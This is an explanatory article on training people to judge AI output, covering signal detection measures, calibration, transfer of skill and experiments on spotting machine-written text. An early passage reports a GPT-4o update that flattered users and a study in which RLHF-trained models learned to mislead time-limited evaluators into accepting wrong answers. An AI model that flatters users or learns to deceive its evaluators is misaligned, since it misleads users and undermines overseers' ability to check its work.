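# Training people to judge AI output, and whether the skill carries over to other models and domains

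## What evaluators are trained to do and how improvement is measured

Evaluator training is instruction or practice that aims to make people better at judging the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An evaluator is anyone who judges such output, for pay or in passing, such as someone who scores a chatbot's answers, approves generated code, or decides whether a profile photo shows a real person. In experiments by several research groups, people study examples, learn rules or get feedback on their guesses, and then take a test. The experiments differ considerably in what people judge and how researchers score them. A higher score after training can mean that people have learned to tell good output from bad, or real from generated, but it can also mean that they have only become more suspicious.

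Errors in these judgements matter because other decisions depend on the judgements, including how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators called raters score a model's answers or say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. If many raters make the same mistake, the model can learn it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and, combined with other changes, had probably made the problem worse.

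Training a model on human approval can also make its errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared the output of small models before and after RLHF. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but in one of the question-answering set-ups the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and on the programs the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The models and exact figures are now dated, but the experiment shows that an evaluator's skill depends on the model being evaluated.

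Programmers face the problem in code review, where one developer reads another's changes before they enter a product. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Developers told them that AI tools had increased the number and size of the changes waiting for review, and that tired reviewers sometimes skimmed the changes or did not read them.

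### Three tasks

"Judging AI output" covers three tasks. Origin detection means deciding whether an AI or a human made an item. Checking means deciding whether an answer is true or a program works. Grading means deciding how useful, clear or well made an item is. Checking and grading together make up quality judgement, and both tasks are the same whether an AI or a human made the item.

The AI model that produced an item is its generator. A language model writes text or code by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes images using two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The synthetic faces in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* came from StyleGAN3, which is a GAN, as is its predecessor, StyleGAN2. A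 diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains, usually guided by a written description.

Most training experiments use origin detection, largely because the right answers are easy to establish. An experimenter who generated half of the items and collected the other half from people knows which are which. Correctness is harder to establish. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from a dataset in which three to five people without a time limit had settled each answer, and their programming problems from one with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. Learners' grades are harder still to check because there may be no right answer, so the experimenter has to compare them with grades from experts or other learners.

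Skill at origin detection does not show skill at the other two tasks. Humans and language models both write true and false sentences, so knowing which of them wrote a sentence does not establish whether it is true. A learner who notices a misplaced tooth in a generated face has found an artefact, a visible fault left by the generator, but is no better able to judge whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound.

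The available evidence fits this. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 students one dialogue each about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all the dialogues, some accurate and some pseudoscientific. Students who recognised that an AI had taken part rated their dialogue's credibility at 4.11 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. The study is small, and with one dialogue per student it could easily have missed a weak relation between recognising the AI and judging credibility. Still, students on average rated the accurate dialogues well above the pseudoscientific ones, so they could judge content to some extent, and knowing the source did not seem to help them do so.

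Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, asked 144 students at Japanese universities to rate haiku and to guess who had written them. Ratings for qualities such as fluency and coherence predicted whether a student would call a poem human, but not whether the student was right. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid as the doctors' own. None of these studies trained anyone, so they leave open whether practice at identifying AI output might help people judge its quality, or the reverse. An experiment can settle that only by testing both skills.

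### Telling discrimination from suspicion

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. It is a poor guide to learning because it mixes how well evaluators can tell AI items from human ones with how readily they answer "AI". Separating these requires both the hit rate, which is the share of AI items that the evaluator calls AI, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of human items that the evaluator calls AI.

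Either number alone can overstate an evaluator's skill. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared people and AI models at this task. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the AI portraits, against about 85% for the human observers, but it also labeled 68% of the real photographs as AI, compared with about 14% for the humans. The humans were the better judges overall, but a test made only of AI portraits would have ranked the model above them.

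Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first applied to perception, turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of leaning. It supposes that every item gives the evaluator some impression of artificiality. The impression is stronger on average for AI items, but it varies, so that some human items feel more artificial than some AI ones. The evaluator answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, with H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

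d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the horizontal axis of the normal distribution's bell-shaped curve. The curve is centred on zero, and the axis is measured in standard deviations. The value z(p) is the point on the axis with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the average impressions that AI items and human items make on the evaluator. A value of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell them apart, and larger values mean better discrimination. The criterion, or c, is the position of the evaluator's threshold relative to the neutral point between the two averages. A c of 0 means the evaluator leans neither way, a negative c means they lean towards saying "AI", and a positive c means they lean towards saying "human". *Examining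 human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* uses the opposite convention, in which a negative c means a leaning towards "real", so readers may need to reverse the sign of c before comparing figures from different papers.

A learner might start with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(40%) is −0.25, d' is 0.25 and c is 0.13, which means weak discrimination and a slight leaning towards "human". After a course, the hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 60.7%, so z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is 0.27. d' is still 0.25, but c has moved to −0.40.

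| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 60.7% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy when 80% of items are AI | 52% | 64% |
| Accuracy when 50% of items are AI | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy when 20% of items are AI | 58% | 45% |

Suspicion can raise a learner's score without improving their ability to tell AI items from human ones. On a test with 80 AI items and 20 human items, a learner gets 40 AI items and 12 human items right before the course, and 56 and about 8 after it. Accuracy rises from 52% to 64% because the learner answers "AI" more often and most of the items are AI. Someone who answered "AI" to every item would score 80%. The same shift would leave accuracy unchanged on an evenly divided test and lower it on a test with mostly human items.

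*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to recognise fake news. It found that the apparent benefit came mainly from players becoming more likely to distrust true and false items alike.

The same arithmetic works for checking correctness, with errors replacing AI items. A hit is an error the evaluator catches, and a false alarm is a correct statement the evaluator rejects. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, use this approach in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). They observe that a test which scores only hits "rewards suspicion", so they place true but surprising statements among the errors. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted,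 which in the terms above is a miss, not a false alarm.

A leaning is not always a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which they call β*:

β* = [P(true) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here P(true) and P(error) are the shares of true and false statements, V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving a true statement alone and of catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. The evaluator should object once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from an error as from a true statement. If errors are common or C_M is large, β* is low and readers are right to be suspicious. But telling people that errors are common or serious is often enough to make them more suspicious, without a course. To support the claim that people judge better, training has to increase d'.

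Surveys of professionals have the same ambiguity. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review code from humans and from AI. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI code, and 44% would block approval of AI code while doubts remained, compared with 19% for human code. These answers describe a stricter threshold, but a questionnaire about habits can't show whether the reviewers are also any better at telling faulty code from sound code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, while labeling the author as human or AI made no clear difference.

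The measure d' also has limits. It is independent of leaning only if the impressions from both kinds of item follow normal distributions with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption about spread particularly suspect, and yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to check it. Some caution is therefore needed when a small rise in d' comes with a large shift in c. Short tests are also a problem, because someone who catches all ten AI items has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix, also applied to false alarms, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI items, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

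Some experiments avoid most of this by showing items in pairs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw two texts at a time, one human and one AI, and had to say which was which. General suspicion doesn't help with this task, because exactly one of the texts is AI. As long as people do not favour, say, whichever text comes first, accuracy on pairs measures sensitivity directly. The learner in the table would get about 57% of pairs right both before and after the course. Outside experiments, though, people seldom have a matching human text for comparison.

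### Calibration

Evaluators also differ in how well they know their own reliability. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose someone makes 20 judgements, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. With perfect calibration, nine of the first group and six of the second would be right. If the person instead gets six right in each group, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 60%, so the person is overconfident by 15 points. The answers given with 90% confidence are also right no more often than those given with 60%.

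Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. A reader who gets 55% right and lowers their stated confidence from 80% to 55% is no better at the task but is much safer to work with, because they will ask for a second opinion. The Czech researchers therefore recorded confidence as well as accuracy, to see whether feedback would correct people's view of their own competence.

Researchers need to collect evaluators' stated confidence carefully. Wen and colleagues let evaluators choose between 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and designed the payment to discourage answers of 50%. They warn against reading the replies as true probabilities.

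### Transfer and retention

A learner can do well on a test by remembering the training items, so a useful test must at least use new items from the same generator, and more than a few of them. In the haiku study, recognition depended strongly on the particular poem, so a few easy poems in the second test could make it look as if people had learned.

The next step up is testing people on output from a new generator. Faults differ from model to model, and a newer model may lack the ones that a course taught. Even without training, accuracy can depend on the generator. In the haiku experiment, students were right about half the time on poems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and StableLM-7B, no better than guessing, and between 59% and 67% of the time on poems by three other models. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) likewise reports markedly different sensitivity in two series of experiments, one with answers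 from GPT-4 and the other from GPT-5.

Moving to a new kind of content, such as from faces to landscapes or from essays to code, is a larger jump. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of origin detection and extracted 34 estimates of accuracy. Accuracy was clearly above chance in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and only two of the 24 for text. The studies varied too much for a strict comparison, but such large differences in starting accuracy are a reason not to assume that a gain on one kind of content will appear on another.

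Transfer means that a gain holds when the items, generator or content change. Retention means that it lasts over time, which researchers test after days or months without further practice. If they test people a year later only on output from that year's models and find that the gain has gone, they can't tell whether people have forgotten what they learned or whether it no longer applies. To find out, they must include some output from the original generator in the follow-up.

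Any test of transfer also needs to compare trained people with untrained people on the new generator. Suppose trained people score 75% on the familiar generator and 60% on a new one. If untrained people score 52% on the new one, part of the gain from training has carried over despite the drop.

### What the study designs rule out

In a pre-post design, the same people take a test before and after the training, so skill they already had can't explain a higher score on the second test. Their scores could still rise because they had practice from the first test or because the second test was easier.

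A control group deals with the first of these. Its members take both tests, with either no training or an unrelated activity in between. In many of the fake-news experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the control group played an irrelevant game. Any gain in the control group must come from practice, familiarity with the format or an easier second test, so only the trained group's additional gain can count as an effect of training. The comparison is fair if participants are assigned to groups at random, as the 184 participants in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* were.

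Counterbalancing corrects for differences in difficulty between tests. Half of the participants take set A before training and set B after, and the other half take them in the opposite order. If set B is six points easier and the training adds three points, the first half would appear to gain nine points and the second half to lose three. The average of the two is three points, the actual effect of the training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes this kind of design.

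None of these designs can separate a better ability to recognise AI output from a greater readiness to say "AI". That readiness is a real effect of a course, so it will show up against a control group and in both orders of the test. The course for intelligence analysts included 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which could by itself teach people to expect AI, so the researchers calculated d' and c as well as accuracy. A stricter comparison would warn the control group that many of the images are AI, without teaching them how to recognise them. If the trained group did no better than the warned group, the instruction would have added nothing to the warning.

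## What earlier research found about practice, calibration and transfer

Before AI output was common, psychologists trained people to estimate areas, recognise painters' styles, answer quiz questions with the right degree of confidence and forecast political events. Their results show what people need in order to learn such judgements, and how much of the improvement carries over to a different task.

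### Deliberate practice

Experience alone often doesn't make people better. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, cited typesetters with about ten years in the job who improved by more than half once they were offered a bonus. They proposed that experts owe their skill to deliberate practice, meaning activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance". They contrasted this with play, which people do for enjoyment, and with work, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people keep to methods they already know. A batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, but can face several hundred in three hours with a practice pitcher, many of them aimed at one weakness.

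Ericsson and colleagues list several conditions for effective practice. Learners must want to improve and make an effort, and the task must suit what they already know. They need immediate, informative feedback and repetition of the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher also diagnoses their errors, chooses exercises and decides when to make them harder. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people improve very little. By this standard, most evaluation of AI output is work rather than practice. A developer who approves generated code before a deadline has little reason to try a new way of reading it, and may never hear about the faults they missed.

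The main evidence came from violinists at a music academy. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice largely accounts for differences in expert performance. But the hours were the musicians' own estimates, and promising violinists may practise more. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* and found a substantial but considerably smaller effect. Hours of practice no longer distinguished all three levels of skill.

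Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald ran a broader test in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014), combining 157 estimates from 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of variance explained, so about 12% of the variation in people's performance went along with differences in their practice. They later corrected their figures and give the new ones in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

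| Domain | Variance explained, 2014 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All domains | 12% | 14% |

Professions are the closest match to evaluators' work, but the figure for them rests on only seven estimates from 321 people, in jobs such as programming, flying military aircraft and refereeing soccer. The predictability of an activity may matter more than its field. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency.

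Ericsson replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell reserve the term for individual training by a qualified teacher, who sets a goal the learner can picture and an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. They use "purposeful practice" for similar efforts without such a teacher, and "naive practice" for merely doing the activity. Among only the studies that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice and for measuring performance, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement.

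Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson's own definition had changed over the years, sometimes requiring a teacher and sometimes not. In an earlier reply he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice and some he had co-written. This inconsistency is hard to justify. Macnamara and Maitra's study also gave little support for requiring a teacher, since teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance in performance than practice alone. Ericsson and Harwell are still right that an hour of focused correction should not count the same as an hour of routine work.

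The dispute matters less for evaluator training than it may seem, because it concerns why some people end up better than others. If everyone took the same course and it raised each person's score by 20 points, practice would explain none of the variance in their scores. Macnamara and colleagues excluded experiments comparing trained people with untrained ones. Both sides accept that training can produce very large gains, as it did for a student who went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours.

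### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but reached a shared answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory. This requires cues that reliably go with the outcome, and enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can often sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon find out who was ill. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

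An evaluator might sort profile photos into real and generated, and be told the right answer after each one. If the generator often draws mismatched earrings, the evaluator should learn to associate them with generated photos, perhaps without being able to name the cue. Both conditions for learning hold here, because the cue is regular and the evaluator gets feedback. If the generator leaves no regular trace, feedback will teach the evaluator nothing, even after a thousand photos. Ramos's review found poor accuracy on text, but only a training experiment can show whether readers were close to guessing because the texts contained no usable cues or because nobody had ever shown them which cues to use.

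A rater who scores chatbot answers all day but never learns which ones were wrong cannot discover which habits work. The cues may be excellent, such as an invented reference, which is strong evidence of an unreliable answer. But if long answers feel more trustworthy to the rater, nothing in the job will correct that impression. On Kahneman and Klein's account, this rater may well grow more confident without growing more accurate, because confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality.

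Many people who look at images online are worse off than the rater, because the feedback they do get is skewed. They hear about the fakes that they or someone else exposed, but not about those that fooled everyone, so their record looks better than it is. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to check. His predictions often came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

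Expertise also varies across tasks within the same job. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein believe this unevenness is normal. A programmer with years of useful feedback about code that crashes may have had almost none about security flaws, and may not recognize the limits of their skill.

### Training people to know how reliable they are

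Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, seems easier to train than judgement itself. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 assessments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with three sessions.

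The gain carried over modestly to questions that differed in difficulty or subject, and to questions with four possible answers. It did not carry over to giving ranges for unknown quantities or to distinguishing European handwriting from American. The handwriting task is the one most similar to origin detection.

People probably improved this quickly because they learned a simple correction. Someone whose "90% sure" answers turn out to be right 75% of the time can discover this in one session and start saying 75%. But the correction fits only tasks of similar difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on very easy ones, so someone who has learned to say 75% is still far too confident on a task where they are guessing.

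Calibration and discrimination seem to need different kinds of training. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence, while information about the subject they were judging improved discrimination. An evaluator may therefore need both a record of past scores and instruction in what to look for. Calibration can also improve without feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people's confidence became more appropriate when they wrote down a reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason in its favour.

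The largest test of this kind of training took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports two years of results from one of the five competing university groups. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a short course in probability, a course in imagining scenarios, or no training. The probability course warned forecasters about common biases and taught them to average estimates when they had several and to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For instance, to estimate how likely a president is to lose power within a year, a forecaster would first ask how often presidents in similar positions do.

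The group scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it does not. The score combines calibration with resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training improved both, as did working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together. Overconfidence was small to begin with, at about 3 percentage points over the longer tournament, and training and teamwork together reduced it to about 1.

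This is stronger evidence than the quiz experiments, because the questions were new, the outcomes were real and the course improved discrimination as well as confidence. The skill was also general by design. Reference classes and averaging apply to elections as well as wars, while advice to look for a misplaced tooth applies to far fewer cases.

### How far a skill carries over

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice strengthens general faculties such as observation. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they had improved considerably. They also took tests with other targets before and after the practice. They improved less on these tests than on the practised task, though they should have improved equally on both if the practice had sharpened observation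 in general. In related experiments on judging magnitudes, much of the gain disappeared even when the new items closely resembled those in the training.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share identical elements. The two marking tasks both involve scanning lines of print and making a mark, but the letters to look for differ. Later work on expertise fits this idea. Ericsson and colleagues note that experts have an exceptional memory for typical material from their field, but remember random rearrangements of that material no better than other people do.

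The account does not define in advance what counts as an element, so anyone can explain a success afterwards by pointing to something the tasks had in common, or a failure by pointing to a difference. It makes a prediction only if the researcher lists the shared elements before the test. For evaluator training, that means recording which artefacts or types of error the old and new generators both produce.

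A century of experiments after Thorndike and Woodworth did not settle how far learning transfers. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argue that researchers had been using the term "far transfer" for different things, so a single figure for it is misguided. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three describe what transfers: how specific or general the learned skill is, whether the researcher measures speed, accuracy or a change of approach, and whether people have to remember the skill unprompted or only carry it out when told. The other six describe how the setting changes. The examples here are for someone who has practised detecting generated faces.

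| Dimension | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Other generated faces | Generated medical advice |
| Physical context | The same laboratory | At home, on a phone |
| Time | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Functional context | Another test | Deciding whether to answer a stranger |
| Social context | Alone | In a team |
| Modality | Other pictures | Voice recordings |

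Most tests of evaluator training stay close to the middle column and include instructions to look for AI items. A person scrolling through messages has to remember to look without being told, so a good test score may overstate how often the training helps in daily life.

The taxonomy can also understate a change of generator. Testing people on faces from a new model, on the same screen and in the same afternoon as their training, is a small change in every row. By Thorndike and Woodworth's account, the change could still be large if the new model no longer makes the faults that people learned to find.

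### Mixed examples

The order of training examples can matter too. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed students six paintings by each of 12 little-known artists. They presented some artists' paintings one after another and mixed the other artists' paintings together. The students then saw new paintings by the same artists and had to say who had painted each one.

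Interleaving helped students learn, although Kornell and Bjork had expected it to hurt by making an artist's common features harder to notice. Most students believed they had learned better from seeing an artist's paintings in a row, even after a test in which they had done worse on the artists shown that way. Learners' opinion of a course is evidently a poor guide to its value.

One explanation is that alternating between categories draws attention to what separates them, while seeing one category at a time draws attention to what its members share. Carvalho and Goldstone (2014), in *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, report that interleaving helps most when the categories are very similar. That would favour mixing AI and human items in a course, since the two are now often hard to tell apart. But Kornell and Bjork tested students on new paintings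 by artists they had already studied, which corresponds to new items from a familiar generator. They did not test whether the students would learn a new artist's style any faster.

### What to expect when the generator keeps changing

Suppose a learner takes a course on one generator, in a field where new models replace old ones every few months. If the course gives feedback after each item and the generator leaves regular artefacts, the learner should improve quickly on new items from that generator. Months of judging without feedback should help much less, however many items the learner sees.

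The gain from training should shrink with the next model in proportion to the artefacts that have disappeared. Some of it should survive if the two models share an architecture or a typical fault. A learned cue can also become harmful. Someone who has learned that generated hands have six fingers may take a normal hand as proof that a photo is real, and so do worse on the new model's images than someone untrained.

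Confidence should fall more slowly than accuracy, because without feedback the learner can't tell that the old cues have stopped working. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that a single session of feedback on the new model's output might be enough to correct the learner's confidence. Restoring the learner's ability to tell good output from bad should take longer, because somebody first has to find out what the new faults are.

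Courses that mix output from several models should work better than courses that use only one, provided the models share faults that the next model also has. Interleaving can help learners find those shared faults.

Quality judgement should hold up better than origin detection in one respect, because the facts of medicine and the rules of a programming language stay the same when the generator changes, so knowledge of them remains an identical element. Knowledge of a particular model's typical errors can become outdated. A reviewer who has learned to check one model's code mainly for missing error handling may look in the wrong place when the next model's code handles errors well but doesn't follow the specification.

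## Teaching readers to recognise machine-written text

Untrained readers usually do little better than chance when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Three training experiments published between 2021 and 2025 suggest that the texts contain usable cues, and that readers do poorly in large part because they rely on the wrong ones.

### What untrained readers look for

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate five passages each on a scale from definitely human-written to definitely machine-generated. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, about half written by people and the rest by GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. The workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, with GPT-3.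 In the GPT-3 experiments, they rated about two-thirds of the passages as human-written.

Clark and colleagues also sorted the reasons in 150 of the workers' comments on these passages. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, punctuation and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text meant. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Workers also disagreed about whether spelling and grammar errors pointed to a machine or a human. One judged a text human because its grammar and punctuation seemed too good for a bot, and another because it lacked an Oxford comma, which the worker thought a computer would have included. Others underestimated the subjects a language model can write about. They took a mention of love as a sign of a human author, or took quotations in a news article as one because an AI cannot interview anyone.

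Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found similar mistakes in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022). They tested people on self-descriptions from dating profiles, job applications and rental listings. Readers treated first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, although both were as common in the AI descriptions as in the human ones. Repetition and nonsense were better cues, since readers in a separate labelling task marked the AI descriptions as repetitive or nonsensical more often than the human ones. In *A moral Turing test*, where GPT-3.5 gave judgements on moral questions, participants again relied on first-person wording, though they did better than chance.

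Several years of exposure to chatbots do not seem to have corrected these ideas. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people. On average, participants rated the output of six language models as no more machine-like than human writing. This was true of GPT-4o and of models that are small by current standards, with as few as 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

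### Short lessons before the test

Clark and colleagues repeated the GPT-3 experiment with 1,170 new workers, who first took one of three short lessons. In the instructions lesson, workers read advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. In the examples lesson, they judged three practice passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each one, for instance that a story kept repeating itself and went nowhere. The comparison lesson used the same passages and explanations, but workers saw each passage beside one from the other source (human or machine) with the same opening, and chose which one they thought the machine had written.

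The table gives the share of correct answers. Its last two columns are averages over the three kinds of text, calculated from the published figures assuming that exactly half the passages were machine-written.

| Lesson | Stories | News | Recipes | All | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 35% |
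| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 45% |

Only the examples lesson produced a statistically significant gain, and only across stories, news and recipes combined. No lesson made a significant difference for any one kind of text alone.

Much of the change came from workers answering "machine" more readily. The comparison lesson raised the hit rate by 14 points but also raised the false alarm rate by 10, so d' reached only about 0.13. The examples lesson raised the hit rate just as much but the false alarm rate by only 4 points, which took d' from about zero to just under 0.3. Some extra suspicion was reasonable because untrained workers had leaned heavily towards answering "human".

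The lesson with examples also made workers more confident. They marked 65% of their answers "definitely", up from 50%, while their accuracy rose by only five percentage points. The reasons they gave for their answers improved, and half of those reasons now concerned content.

The training consisted of only three practice passages, far fewer than the hundreds of corrected attempts that deliberate practice can involve, and each worker then judged only five passages. The untrained group also came from the earlier experiment, so workers were not randomly assigned to training. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviewers who suspect AI authorship, still cites the 55% figure as evidence that training does not close the gap. Three examples are too few to support that conclusion about training in general. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of research on the subject,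 reports that teachers of English as a second language went from 61% to 67% on AI-written essays after minimal exposure and some self-training.

Clark and colleagues also concluded that if readers focus mainly on spelling and style, asking them how human a text seems is a poor way to grade a language model. They advised researchers to ask instead whether the text is useful.

### Practice in a game

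In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave readers much more practice with an online game. A human wrote the first sentence of each ten-sentence passage, and the player sees the others one at a time. At some point a language model usually takes over and writes the rest. After each new sentence, the player decides whether a human or a machine wrote it. When the player answers "machine", the round ends and the game shows who wrote each sentence.

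A player earns five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for stopping too early. Players averaged 2.08 points per round, compared with 1.31 for random guessing, and found the exact sentence 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They averaged only 2.75 even when the passage switched to an unrelated news article, so a score well below five doesn't mean the text had no cues.

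The players were students in two sections of a university course on AI. Group A got basic instructions and fixed course credit for 30 minutes of play. Group B got a detailed guide to the errors that language models make, and credit that grew with their points. Group B's scores rose with the number of rounds played (a correlation of 0.42), while group A's did not (−0.06). Dugan and colleagues concluded that people can learn to detect machine-written text.

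Both groups saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone apparently did not help group A. Group B got both the guide and the incentive, and its members also practised more, averaging 148 rounds each in the final data against 46 in group A, so it is unclear what helped them. In a survey after the game, having read the guide was the best predictor of a student's score, but stronger students may be more likely to read guides.

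Another difficulty is that the scoring rule favours late answers. If the model is equally likely to take over at each point, a player who always stops at the second sentence averages 0.5 points, while one who always stops at the sixth, or at any later sentence, averages 1.5 without reading the text. Some students noticed that late answers scored higher. Dugan and colleagues removed runs of five or more identical answers, which came to 3,694 answers from 61 of the 241 players.

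This filter would not have removed players who only learned to wait a little longer. Their scores would have risen without their getting any better at telling machine text from human text, much as an evaluator who becomes more suspicious scores higher on a test made up mostly of AI text. Waiting cannot explain all of group B's skill, since its average was 2.13, but it could explain some of the improvement.

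Scores also varied by genre. With the largest GPT-2 model, players averaged 2.00 points on recipes, 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories. Recipes were probably easier because they open with a list of ingredients, so a player can catch a step that adds cream when cream isn't on the list.

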